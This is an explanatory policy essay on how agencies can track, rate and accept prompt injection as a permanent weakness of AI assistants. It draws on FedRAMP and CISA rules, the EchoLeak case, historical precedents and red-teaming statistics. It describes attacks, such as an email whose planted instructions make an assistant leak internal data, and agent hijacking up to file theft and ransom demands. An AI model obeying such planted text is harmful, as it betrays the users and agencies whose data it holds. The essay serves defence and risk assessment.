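A vulnerability is fully mitigated when it still exists but either its likelihood or its impact has become negligible. A permanent vulnerability can therefore be fully mitigated. In October 2026, FedRAMP added a rating of zero to its impact scale for cases where exploitation is extremely unlikely to harm any agency. An assistant that suggests lunch venues from public web pages might qualify, but one that briefs officials before a decision would not, because a planted falsehood in the briefing is itself a harm. A provider could also try to argue that the likelihood is negligible,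 since FedRAMP gives no figure for "negligible". An accreditor should be wary of such a claim if it rests only on a high score in a fixed set of tests, for the reasons Nasr and colleagues gave.

An accepted vulnerability is one that the provider does not intend to fully mitigate or remediate, or one that it has not dealt with, or will not deal with, within 192 days of evaluation, the maximum period FedRAMP allows. If the provider of the assistant completed its evaluation on 7 December 2026, that period would end on 17 June 2027. A provider that has no mechanism for separating instructions from data, and no prospect of making the impact negligible, already knows that it will not fix the weakness in time. It should therefore label the weakness accepted from the start, rather than spend those months calling it "overdue", the term for a vulnerability that the provider still intends to fix.

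### Meeting the deadline without touching the flaw

FedRAMP's deadlines depend on the potential agency impact, which the provider rates from 0 to 5, and on the two labels for reach and exploitability. They also vary by certification class, from A (minimal assurance) to D. The table gives the maximum times for Class C, counted from the evaluation, which should happen within five days of detection.

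| Impact rating | Expected effect of exploitation | Likely exploitable and internet-reachable | Likely exploitable, not internet-reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Debilitating for more than one agency | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| 4 | Debilitating for one agency, or disruptive for more than one | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| 3 | Disruptive for one agency | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
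| 2 | Narrow effects on one or more agencies | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

FedRAMP calls an effect narrow if it compromises an extremely limited amount and type of agency data, disruptive if it compromises large amounts or many types, and debilitating if it compromises most of the data. It sets equivalent thresholds for service interruptions. If the provider does not know the effect, it should assume the worst until it has proof otherwise.

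The assistant can search internal documents at several agencies, so a successful attack could plausibly expose large amounts of data at more than one of them. That gives a rating of 4, and FedRAMP says that the provider should reach a lower rating within four days. Partial mitigation is enough, so the provider doesn't have to fix the model in that time, which no one could do.

On the third day, the provider changes the ordinary code around the model so that no session can both open web pages and search internal documents. The model is still as easy to fool, and a planted page can still distort an answer, but it can no longer be used to steal documents. The provider re-evaluates the weakness and rates it 2, which meets the deadline. At that rating, the table allows 48 days from evaluation for the next reduction.

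The agencies are much safer than they were, though this may look like a loophole. David C also recommends limiting the damage this way. A deadline for repairing the model would only have led to false promises.

The rating can also fall without any improvement, because the provider sets it. Lunato and Hughes, writing for the vendor Knox, regard the new rules as progress but object that a provider can still choose the agency's impact rating arbitrarily. In October, FedRAMP clarified that the rating should reflect the *likely* impact, which gives a provider more discretion than David C's worst-case method.

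Providers also have incentives to choose a low rating. A Class C provider should treat an internet-reachable, likely exploitable vulnerability rated above 3 as a reportable incident until the rating comes down, even if nobody has attacked it. A rating of 3 avoids this. It therefore helps for an agency to ask what the provider changed in the system to justify a lower rating. Separating web sessions from document sessions is a good reason, but a revised estimate of likelihood needs much more evidence behind it.

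A provider may also group related vulnerabilities and handle them as one. This makes sense for prompt injection, because there would be no end to recording every successful phrasing separately. But a single record covering both the assistant and an agent with access to payroll would hide a large difference in impact. Grouping vulnerabilities by what the model can reach would avoid this.

### What the provider has to disclose

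Providers must send agencies a readable report at least once a month. FedRAMP requires eleven items, where they apply, for an ordinary vulnerability and eight for an accepted one. Both lists include when and how the provider found the vulnerability, whether it is internet-reachable and likely exploitable, its current impact rating, and anything else that would help agencies reduce the risk. If the provider has accepted the vulnerability, it must also explain why.

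That explanation could be the most valuable part of the record. The provider could use it to specify which part of the weakness it cannot remove, what it has done to limit the damage, and what would have to change before it could close the entry. Writing only "inherent to language models" would be accurate but would give an agency very little information.

The shorter list omits the provider's estimate of when it will next lower the rating and to what level, as well as earlier ratings and the date of each reduction. Leaving out the estimate is honest if no further reduction is expected. The missing history is more of a problem, because an agency can no longer tell from the report whether a 2 used to be a 4, or when it changed. FedRAMP can require more information from a provider in some circumstances, and an agency could ask for the history in its contract.

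Providers must not reveal details that would likely help attackers, but they must disclose enough for an informed decision about the risk. This should be easier than usual with prompt injection. The weakness is publicly known, so the provider can describe it frankly and withhold only the attack texts that currently work.

The label "accepted" can mislead. Under the older rules, an authorising official or an independent assessor had to agree that a finding was an operational requirement. Under the new ones, the provider marks a vulnerability as accepted because of its own intentions or because 192 days have passed. At that point, nobody in government has accepted the vulnerability, and the agency's official still has to decide whether to run a system that depends on the service.

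The authorising official may not hear about the weakness, even if everyone follows the guidance. FedRAMP recommends that agencies review accepted and overdue vulnerabilities only if the rating is above 2, unless the provider recommends mitigations or the service forms part of a higher-risk system. Suppose the provider has rated the assistant's vulnerability to prompt injection 2 and marked it as accepted, with no recommendations for customers. Agency staff filter the monthly report as FedRAMP suggests and never see the entry. The agency's plan of action doesn't list the weakness either, because no one there has knowingly accepted the risk or planned any work.

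An agency can prevent this with a standing instruction to review every accepted vulnerability that involves a language model, whatever its rating. There will be few enough for someone to read them all.

### Directive 26-04 and catalogued flaws

Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which hastened FedRAMP's new rules, takes a different approach. It is meant to make federal agencies fix the most dangerous flaws first and leave the less dangerous ones for later. CISA (2026) issued it on 10 June, and civilian agencies must meet its deadlines from 7 December 2026.

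An agency works out a deadline from four questions. Is the affected asset publicly exposed? Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities? Can an attacker automate the attack? Does the attack give partial or total control? CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations. These are the eight for flaws that attackers can exploit automatically:

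| Situation | Partial control | Total control |
|---|---|---|
| Not on CISA's list, asset not publicly exposed | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not on the list, publicly exposed | 14 days | 3 days |
| On the list, not publicly exposed | 14 days | 3 days, plus a forensic check |
| On the list, publicly exposed | 3 days | 3 days, plus a forensic check |

The forensic check establishes whether an attacker has already compromised the system. The most lenient outcome applies to a flaw that is unlisted, unexposed and hard to exploit automatically. It lets the fix wait until the next major upgrade, but still assumes that the upgrade will contain one.

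The directive relies on CVE identifiers, the public catalogue numbers that vendors and researchers use for particular flaws in particular products. Agencies check the list of exploited vulnerabilities by CVE identifier. According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes answers to three of the four questions for every identifier, leaving each agency to determine only the exposure of the asset. This saves a lot of work when a flaw has an identifier, but prompt injection in general has none, so CISA publishes no answers for it and no repair deadline starts.

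The question about exposure also fits language models poorly. CERT/CC calls an asset publicly exposed if unauthenticated or untrusted parties can access it over a public network. A staff-only assistant behind a login would normally count as unexposed, even if it reads hostile web pages. FedRAMP's term "internet-reachable" covers this case, and FedRAMP says its test goes beyond the directive's.

A law firm and a vendor have read the directive differently on flaws that have no patch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, finds that the guidance does not address them and that CISA treats installing the patch as the default. *How to Meet a 3-Day Remediation SLA* (2026), from Qualys, which sells vulnerability management tools, says that the directive allows mitigation when no patch exists. These readings are closer than they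 seem. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, the deadlines depend on the facts, so mitigation such as taking a system off the internet can lead to a longer deadline. None of this provides a procedure for a flaw that will never have a patch.

FedRAMP goes a little further for cloud providers. It does not require them to fully remediate a vulnerability once they have mitigated it enough that attackers can no longer automate the attack or reach it from the internet. The exception is flaws on CISA's list, which providers should remediate by CISA's date even if they have already fully mitigated them.

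### EchoLeak gets a number

EchoLeak is an example of how vulnerability catalogues handle prompt injection. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security described this attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's email and files. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question, it retrieves the email along with other material, and the instructions cause it to leak internal data. The employee doesn't have to click on anything. The flaw received the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers.

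Suppose an agency applied Directive 26-04 to a flaw like this one. The assistant sits behind a login, so the asset is probably not publicly exposed. An attacker can send emails automatically. The leak covers what one user's assistant can find, which suggests partial control. Under the directive's table, the agency then has 60 days, or 14 if CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Because the vendor makes the repair on its own servers, the agency may have nothing to install. It confirms that the fix is in place and closes the item.

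The CVE number is useful because it gives agencies a common name for the flaw and a way to check that the vendor has acted. If attackers had used the flaw, its addition to CISA's list would have shortened the deadline. If the flaw had also given them total control, it would have triggered a search for intruders.

But the CVE number covers only one attack route through one product. Microsoft could close that route without giving Copilot a reliable way to tell an instruction from a sentence in an email. The next attack of the same kind would need a new number, assessment and deadline. An agency that tracked only CVEs would record a series of flaws repaired on time, but its records wouldn't show that the flaws share a cause that hasn't been fixed.

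Many injection attacks will never get a catalogue number. A developer that trains its next model against hundreds of attack texts has little reason to catalogue each one. The CV screener is even less likely to appear in the catalogue, since the agency may have built it from its own code and a rented model, in which case there are no other customers to warn.

Adding the whole class to the catalogue would not help either. If CISA listed prompt injection itself as an exploited flaw, every agency with a language model would have 3 to 14 days to remediate something that nobody can remediate. Agencies would have to switch the systems off or ask CISA for an exception, and CISA would soon be handling exceptions for most of the government's AI.

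### Keeping the class on the list

The agency can close most of these gaps itself by keeping one open entry on prompt injection for each system that has the weakness. RA-7 does not require an entry after the official has accepted the risk, but its discussion does not forbid one. For the CV screener, the agency would record that the model may follow instructions in a CV, that no available change removes this, and which condition for a repair is missing. The entry would cite the official's signed acceptance and the vendor's own record, with the current impact rating and the change that justified it.

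Individual measures, such as the filter and the removal of the email tool, would have their own dated entries linked to the main one, as would any CVE that affects the product. When Microsoft or another vendor fixes a CVE, the agency would close the linked entry and leave the main one open. CMS's practice of combining similar weaknesses in a single entry is a precedent for this, as long as staff do not close the whole entry because one attack has been fixed.

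The completion date is hard to fill in for a weakness that cannot be repaired. An agency that controls its own form can replace it with the date of the next review and label it as a review date. At CMS, the risk level automatically determines the completion date, so a permanent entry would become "Delayed" within a year at most. It is better there to record the main weakness as an accepted risk and name it in every dated entry that depends on it. Whoever closes the last of those entries will then at least see that the risk was accepted.

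Managers may resist an entry that never closes, particularly if their superiors judge them by the number of open items. The agency could count permanent vulnerabilities separately from overdue work, so that a manager who reports one honestly does not look slower than a colleague who accepted the same weakness and took it off the list.

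## What earlier unpatchable systems show

Governments had often run systems with known, unfixed flaws before language models existed. These included office computers that the maker had stopped patching, weapons that can be patched only at certain bases, and processors whose flaw is part of the design. The results depended a good deal on whether governments could buy something better.

### Software past its support date

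When a vendor stops supporting a product, it no longer fixes newly discovered flaws in it. Control SA-22 in NIST's catalogue covers such products and is part of the standard set of safeguards at every impact level. CSF Tools' *SA-22*, a copy of the current text, says organisations can either replace the component or get support from another source, such as in-house staff who write patches or an outside firm under contract. The accompanying discussion allows exceptions for critical systems where no newer technology exists, and for systems so isolated that nobody can install a replacement. It suggests keeping unsupported components off public networks.

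The previous version of SA-22 was closer to ordinary risk acceptance. According to Cloudaware's *SA-22 Unsupported System Components*, an organisation that needed to keep an unsupported component had to justify this and document the approval. The current version requires a source of patches instead. This is a better requirement for old software, because documenting an approval doesn't fix vulnerabilities, but no agency could meet it for prompt injection.

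SA-22 doesn't really cover prompt injection. Developers support their current models, so an assessor could correctly mark the CV screener as satisfying SA-22 on the same day a hostile CV gets past it.

### Paying for more time with Windows XP

Microsoft ended regular support for Windows XP in April 2014, when much of the British public sector still used it. In September 2013, 85% of the National Health Service's roughly 800,000 PCs ran it. The government paid £5.548 million for another year of security updates for XP and two other old Microsoft products. According to Computer Weekly's *Government signs £5.5m Microsoft deal to extend Windows XP support*, any public body that wanted the updates needed a "robust plan" to leave XP within the year. Officials said that buying once for everyone saved at least £20 million.

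A year later, the government's purchasing body negotiated a renewal of XP support. The departments' technology chiefs, who had not taken part in the talks, vetoed the deal to force the remaining users off XP. Computer Weekly's *Whitehall technology chiefs vetoed new Windows XP support deal* (2015) estimates from the proposed price that up to a third of the government's XP users had still not moved. Departments could still buy their own support, so the deadline was not firm.

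In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware, which locks computers and demands payment, spread around the world and disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 NHS trusts. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, estimates that around 19,000 appointments were cancelled. Five trusts had to divert ambulances. The health department did not know how much the disruption had cost. About 5% of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP.

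Most of the devices infected in the attack ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched two months earlier. Unpatchable machines, such as those running XP, were a minority, and trusts could have protected them too by isolating them from the network, though this would have required some manual work. An agency that worries only about prompt injection could similarly neglect to patch the ordinary servers around its model.

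The condition attached to the extra year was also weakly enforced. The government had told trusts that robust plans were essential, but the National Audit Office found that the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed its advice. The NHS's technology body had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make them improve.

The US Navy's Windows XP support contract shows how delaying a replacement can get more expensive over time. Bekker (2015), in *Hard Data on Windows XP Support Costs from the Navy*, reports that the Navy was paying $9.1 million for a second year of support for 100,000 workstations. A third year would cost roughly twice as much, and the whole contract could reach $30.8 million. The Navy had a reasonable excuse for the delay, because ships at sea can't take their networks down for long maintenance.

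Defense One's *Navy forks over $9.1 million for XP support* (2015) reports that some of the machines belonged to critical command and control systems. It puts the price at $91 per machine and notes that a new operating system would have cost more. A price that low gives little reason to hurry, so the doubling of the price was probably useful. The Navy received patches for its money, but no developer has a patch to sell for prompt injection.

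### Replacement by order

The US government no longer leaves the decision to individual agencies for one class of old equipment, edge devices. These are the firewalls, routers and similar machines at the boundary of a network, reachable from the public internet. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the FBI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that state-backed attackers use unsupported edge devices to get into networks and stay there.

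CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-02, of 5 February 2026, therefore orders civilian agencies to get rid of them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* (2026) sets out the timetable:

- **At once:** update any device for which the vendor still offers a supported version, unless this would hinder a critical function.
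- **Within 3 months:** report every device that is on CISA's list of unsupported models.
- **Within 12 months:** remove the listed devices whose support has ended.
- **Within 18 months:** remove all other unsupported edge devices.
- **Within 24 months:** have a permanent process for finding devices, and removing them before their support ends.

US federal agencies bear the cost of replacing their unsupported edge devices. CISA does not fine agencies that miss a deadline, but Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that CISA and the White House budget office track their progress. The first removals are due in February 2027, so it is too early to judge the result.

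An authorising official normally weighs the risk of an old firewall against the mission it serves. CISA has now made that judgement for every civilian agency, so the official can no longer accept the risk indefinitely. CISA had already done something similar for particular products. *ED 25-03*, its emergency directive on flaws in Cisco security devices, required agencies to disconnect the unsupported ones.

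Orders like these work only if agencies can buy a replacement without the same flaw. An agency that throws out an old firewall can buy a supported one that does the same job. The same order for language models would amount to a ban, because every model an agency could buy instead has the same weakness.

### Weapons that wait for their patches

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Officials on one weapons programme told GAO that they were supposed to install patches within 21 days, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Testing matters because a bad patch could be catastrophic on an aircraft or a missile, rather than just a nuisance as it would be on an email system. Some deployed systems can only receive patches when they return to particular locations. GAO accepts that such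 delays can be valid, and concludes that some weapons operate with known vulnerabilities, "possibly for extended periods".

The terms for accepting these flaws are much looser than those of the XP deals. GAO describes no common end date and no fee that rises each year, and gives no estimate of what leaving the flaws in place costs. The rules for industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment such as a ship's engines, are similarly loose. Many of these systems date from a time when designers assumed that everyone on the network was trustworthy. SA-22's note on such systems states that unsupported parts may have to stay in service and calls for compensating controls, and Directive 26-02 exempts them.

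Between 2012 and 2017, testers found flaws that threatened the mission in nearly every major weapon programme they examined. One team of two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. The testers mostly used fairly simple tools. In one system, the programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the old ones to take control again. Officials had identified a solution and blamed a contractor's error for the failure to implement it. Many of these weapons could therefore have been patched but were not. When programmes have a good excuse for leaving some flaws open, they may find it easier to leave fixable ones open too.

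The operators also noticed little of the testers' activity. One test team worked undetected for several weeks. In another test, the intrusion alarm correctly identified the attack, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red. When testers rebooted one system, the crew suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. Staff using a language model that sometimes gives strange answers for innocent reasons could easily come to dismiss signs of an attack in the same way.

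These figures are old, and they come from systems that were still in development, so programmes may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. GAO also interviewed only nine programme offices, which it did not choose as a representative sample. Its point about connections is less dated. Weapons became easier to attack as designers added software and connected them to more networks, and even a system with no internet connection could be attacked through a USB stick. Many programme officials nevertheless believed their systems were secure, and when GAO asked for evidence, some pointed to a list of the controls they had installed.

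### Spectre, a flaw in the design of processors

Spectre is the closest parallel to prompt injection. Several research teams, one of them at Google, disclosed it in January 2018. It affects most modern processors, including those from Intel and AMD and many Arm designs, so almost every agency owned thousands of vulnerable machines at the time.

The attack exploits a shortcut that processors take when a program has to check something before it continues, such as whether a requested item is in a list. The answer can be slow to arrive from memory, so the processor guesses it from past results and keeps working. If the guess was wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it touched stays briefly in the cache, a small and very fast memory. An attacker's program first trains the processor to guess wrongly, then gets it to touch data that the program isn't allowed to see. The program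 can then work out the secret by timing how quickly different pieces of memory respond.

The processor works as designed, and the guessing accounts for much of its speed. Removing the guessing would remove much of the product's value, as would removing a language model's readiness to follow instructions.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, at first advised people to replace the processor, but soon advised them to install updates instead. Simple processors without speculative execution were available, but they were far too slow for most of the work.

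Chip makers, operating system developers and browser makers then shipped a long series of partial measures that made particular versions of the attack harder. Microsoft expected slowdowns of less than 10% on newer PCs and larger ones on older machines and busy servers. In 2022, researchers at ETH Zurich got around one of the main defences with an attack called Retbleed, and measured slowdowns of 14% to 39% from the patches against it. Each variant tends to get its own catalogue number, so an agency can close one entry after another while systems remain vulnerable to the same class of attack, much as with EchoLeak.

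Google's browser engineers concluded that software could not reliably stop a hostile web page from using Spectre to read other data in the same process (a running program with its own area of memory). Chrome therefore runs different websites in separate processes, which uses about 10% more memory. A page can still use Spectre, but its process holds much less data worth stealing.

Agencies installed the updates and kept their computers. In doing so they accepted the residual risk with no end date, and in many places probably nobody signed anything that named Spectre. This seems to have turned out well so far, as no major public breach has been traced to the flaw. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a Spectre attack leaves nothing in ordinary logs. Still, the main reason no such breach has come to light is likely that most attackers have easier ways in.

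### Five points of comparison

| | Software past its support date | Weapons | Spectre | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a replacement exist? | Yes, a supported product | Often a patch or redesign, but slow and costly | Only much slower processors | Only software that can do much less |
| Can the flaw be isolated? | Yes, by taking the machine off the network | Partly | Largely, by separating programs that do not trust each other | The model must read untrusted text, but its access can be limited |
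| How much skill does an attack take? | Little, once someone has automated it | Little to moderate in GAO's tests | A lot, and the attacker must run code on the machine | Often little, though more against the newest models |
| Does exposure grow as features are added? | Yes, with network connections | Yes, with software and connections | Mainly when strangers' code shares the machine | Yes, with every tool and source of data |
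| Can misuse be detected? | Ransomware is obvious, spying much less so | Operators often missed it | Hardly at all | Unreliably, though the hostile text may stay on file |

An agency cannot get rid of Spectre or prompt injection by buying a newer processor or language model, although the newer one may be better protected. In both cases, the agency can avoid the flaw if it gives up most of the technology's benefit. For example, it could replace its CV screener with a tick-box application form and a program that counts the ticks. That program would ignore any hidden instruction, but it could not judge whether ten years in a related job makes up for a missing diploma.

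Exploiting Spectre takes far more skill than attacking an AI screener. A Spectre attacker needs expert knowledge and a way to run a program on the victim's machine, and gets to read some data, often slowly. A job applicant needs only a CV and some patience, and can do more than read data if the screener has tools. The fact that the government accepted Spectre without much harm is therefore no reassurance about AI systems. The weapons are a better guide to how easy these systems are to attack and how each new connection adds danger.

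### Which lessons carry over

Isolation also applies to the screener, but the agency must limit what the model can reach rather than take it off the network. A hospital can disconnect a scanner that runs XP and still scan patients, whereas the screener has to read outsiders' CVs. Chrome's engineers took the same approach when they stopped relying on preventing the leak. GAO describes a 2013 breach at the retailer Target, which lacked such barriers. Attackers entered its network through a heating and air-conditioning subcontractor, reached the payment system because it shared that network, and took data on 41 million customers.

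Expiry dates can also work for AI systems, provided that the date ends the permission to use the system rather than setting a deadline for fixing the flaw. The XP deals suggest that a date does little on its own. Someone has to check that the agency is keeping its promises in the meantime, and someone who doesn't depend on the system should be able to refuse a renewal, as the technology chiefs did. Raising the price with each extension would also help. For a language model, each renewal could require a new round of attacks by skilled testers, paid for by the office that wants to keep the system.

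Funded replacement is the part of these precedents that does not work for prompt injection. The XP deals and the edge-device directive both treat the risk as temporary, lasting until the agency moves to a product without the problem, but no such product exists for prompt injection. An agency can buy a newer model on which fewer attacks succeed, and this is often worth doing, but it would then have to accept the same weakness again at a lower rate.

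The agency might do more good by spending the money on ways to work without the model. During WannaCry, hospital staff went back to pen and paper, and 20 of the 25 infected acute trusts kept treating urgent and emergency patients. The screener's fallback is a recruiter who reads CVs. If the agency has let its recruiters go because the screener works so well, the authorising official will find it very hard to switch the screener off.

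## Estimating the remaining risk

An agency needs to know how much risk remains after safeguards to decide whether to run the system and how much to spend on a fallback. Test results do not measure this risk directly. A vendor may report that 1% of attacks succeed, but the official accepts the risk for a year or more, and so also needs to know how many attacks are likely in that time and what a successful one could do.

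### Five kinds of "moderate"

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published in 2012 as SP 800-30, sets out a method for federal agencies. Assessors first judge how likely someone is to attempt an attack, and then how likely an attempt is to cause harm. They combine the two into an overall likelihood, rate the impact separately, and look up the level of risk in a table. Both scales have five levels, but the top two levels of likelihood lead to the same results, so they share a column here:

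| Impact | Risk if likelihood is high or very high | Risk if likelihood is moderate | Risk if likelihood is low | Risk if likelihood is very low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | High | Moderate | Low |
| High | High | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Very low |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Very low |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low |

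Five of the 25 combinations of likelihood and impact are rated "moderate". One is for an attack that is almost certain to do serious harm, and another is for an attack that will probably never work but could have several catastrophic effects if it did. An official might refuse the second risk outright but accept the first if staff check the system's output, yet both appear as "moderate" in a summary that gives only the level of risk.

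The likelihood levels are also coarse. NIST describes them as scores that assessors assign based on evidence, experience and judgement, not as statistical probabilities. On the 100-point scale, "moderate" runs from 21 to 79, so a new model that halved the number of successful attacks might leave the rating unchanged. NIST acknowledges that having so few levels makes risks hard to rank, and that experts can reach quite different ratings unless each level is clearly defined. It also allows agencies to use actual numbers.

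A separate NIST scale rates the severity of the vulnerability itself. Its top level, "very high", covers an exposed weakness that could have severe impacts and for which nobody can identify a remedy. Prompt injection therefore gets this rating in any system where it could do severe harm, whether attacks succeed half the time or once in 10,000 tries.

Newer guidance on AI has not changed what the official sees. In *SAFE-AI*, a guide from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025) warn that assessors used to conventional systems may miss threats specific to AI. They add material on AI to the framework's prepare, select and assess steps, but leave the authorise step largely unchanged.

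### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attack success rate usually describes one attempt, but attackers can try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. Each attempt then fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is

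1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p = 1%), 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. With a model ten times as resistant (p = 0.1%), that chance falls to about 10%. If attackers automate their attempts and make 1,000 of them, it returns to 63%, which cancels out the improvement in the model.

If testers try N attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate, p, may be zero or just too low for N attempts to reveal. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% upper bound, the value of p at which all N attacks would still fail 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/N. After 300 attacks without a success, p could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate 100 real attacks would probably include at least one success.

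*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for agents that manage computer networks. Defences that relied on the wording of the prompt or on a second model's judgement let through between 10% and 26% of attacks, while an authorisation check in ordinary code stopped all 240. The 3/N rule gives an upper bound of 1.25% on the check's failure rate, and the researchers report 1.58% from a slightly more cautious formula. However, the 240 attacks were 80 scenarios, each run on three models. If the models tend to fail on the same scenarios, the test is less informative than 240 unrelated attacks would be. Counting only the 80 scenarios raises the bound to 3.75%.

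### Where both formulas mislead

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the repeated-attempt formula with a warning that it may not describe attacks that adapt or targets that differ in difficulty. These two problems cause errors in opposite directions.

When attacks or targets differ, the formula can overstate the effect of repetition. Suppose 100 attackers each have a different hostile text. One text always works and the other 99 never do, so the average success rate is 1%. If one attacker is picked at random and sends their text 100 times, the chance of at least one success is still 1%, but the formula gives 63%. The formula is right only if each attempt uses a new random draw from all 100 texts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes a similar distinction between fresh random attempts and repeated attempts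 on a single target.

When attackers adapt, the formula underestimates the risk, because someone who learns from each failure is more likely to succeed on the tenth try than on the first. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for the ways adversaries respond to a safeguard, such as waiting, picking an easier target, using more resources or changing their method. A measured p therefore depends on the attackers in the test as well as on the model.

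The 3/N bound has the same limitation because it applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) found that Gemini 4 Argon resisted weaker automated attackers in all 100 test scenarios. It resisted the strongest attacker in only 87 scenarios when that attacker had 150 tries at each, and in 66 when the attacker had its full budget. After the first result, the 3/N rule would have suggested that at most 3% of such scenarios were vulnerable.

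### The agent-hijacking tests of January 2025

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre, encountered both problems early. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. "Agent hijacking" is CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with simulated settings such as an office and a bank.

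The strongest attack already in use succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other simulated settings, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

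CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affected the success rate on five harmful tasks. They ranged in severity from sending a stranger a harmless email to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to work, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so the agent must have kept resisting some of the tasks. Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern when it operated a graphical interface.

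Success rates also varied widely between the tasks behind the 57% average. Attempts to make the agent run a malicious script often worked, and such an attack would be very damaging. Bulk theft of data worked less often, but CAISI argues that its consequences are too serious to ignore. An official therefore needs a separate success rate for each kind of harm.

### Public results from 2026

The model in those tests is now two years old, and single attempts succeed far less often against many newer ones. The testing company Gray Swan held a public competition with CAISI, the UK institute and several developers, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini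 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's reply also concealed it from the user.

Although the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 was only 0.5%, participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, without levelling off. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises that participants found at least one successful attack on each model.

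Unlike a stranger writing to an agency, the competition's attackers could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks and advise against reading them as measures of security in real use. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so an agency can ask a vendor for newer results.

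In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much persistence helps an attacker. They gave seven models 1,024 web-browsing tasks on pages containing hostile text, most of it copied from real websites. If the text failed, an automated attacker revised it based on the agent's response, for up to 64 attempts in all. The table compares four of their results with what the repeated-attempt formula predicts from the first attempt.

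| Model | Success with the original text | Formula's prediction for 64 attempts | Measured success within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% |

The formula's estimate is far too high for Sonnet 5, far too low for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2, and about right for Flash-Lite. An agency that compared only the first column of results would have preferred Kimi K2 to Sonnet 5, even though a persistent attacker almost always beat Kimi K2 and usually failed against Sonnet 5.

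The attackers' success rate also depended on the type of harm. Within 64 attempts, they succeeded in 41% of the tasks where the goal was to change Sonnet 5's answer, but in only 8% of those where the goal was to make it change something else, such as a file or a message.

Chen and colleagues also found that the models tended to fail on the same tasks. Attackers beat all seven models on 28% of the tasks. Multiplying the models' failure rates, which assumes that they fail independently, gives about 12%. An agency that uses a second model to check the first should therefore not multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

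The measured success rate also depends on how testers count successes. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% when a language model judged the outcomes and 15.4% when fixed rules did. It also found that more capable models are not consistently safer. With the language model as judge, attacks on GPT-5 succeeded about three times as often as attacks on the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

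### A benefits agency's inbox

Suppose a benefits agency wants an assistant to handle the 2,000 emails it receives from the public each day. The assistant sorts the emails, looks up claims and sends replies. It can also change the address and bank account recorded on a claim. Assume that 1 email in 10,000 carries an injection attack. The agency receives 730,000 emails a year, so 73 of them will be attacks.

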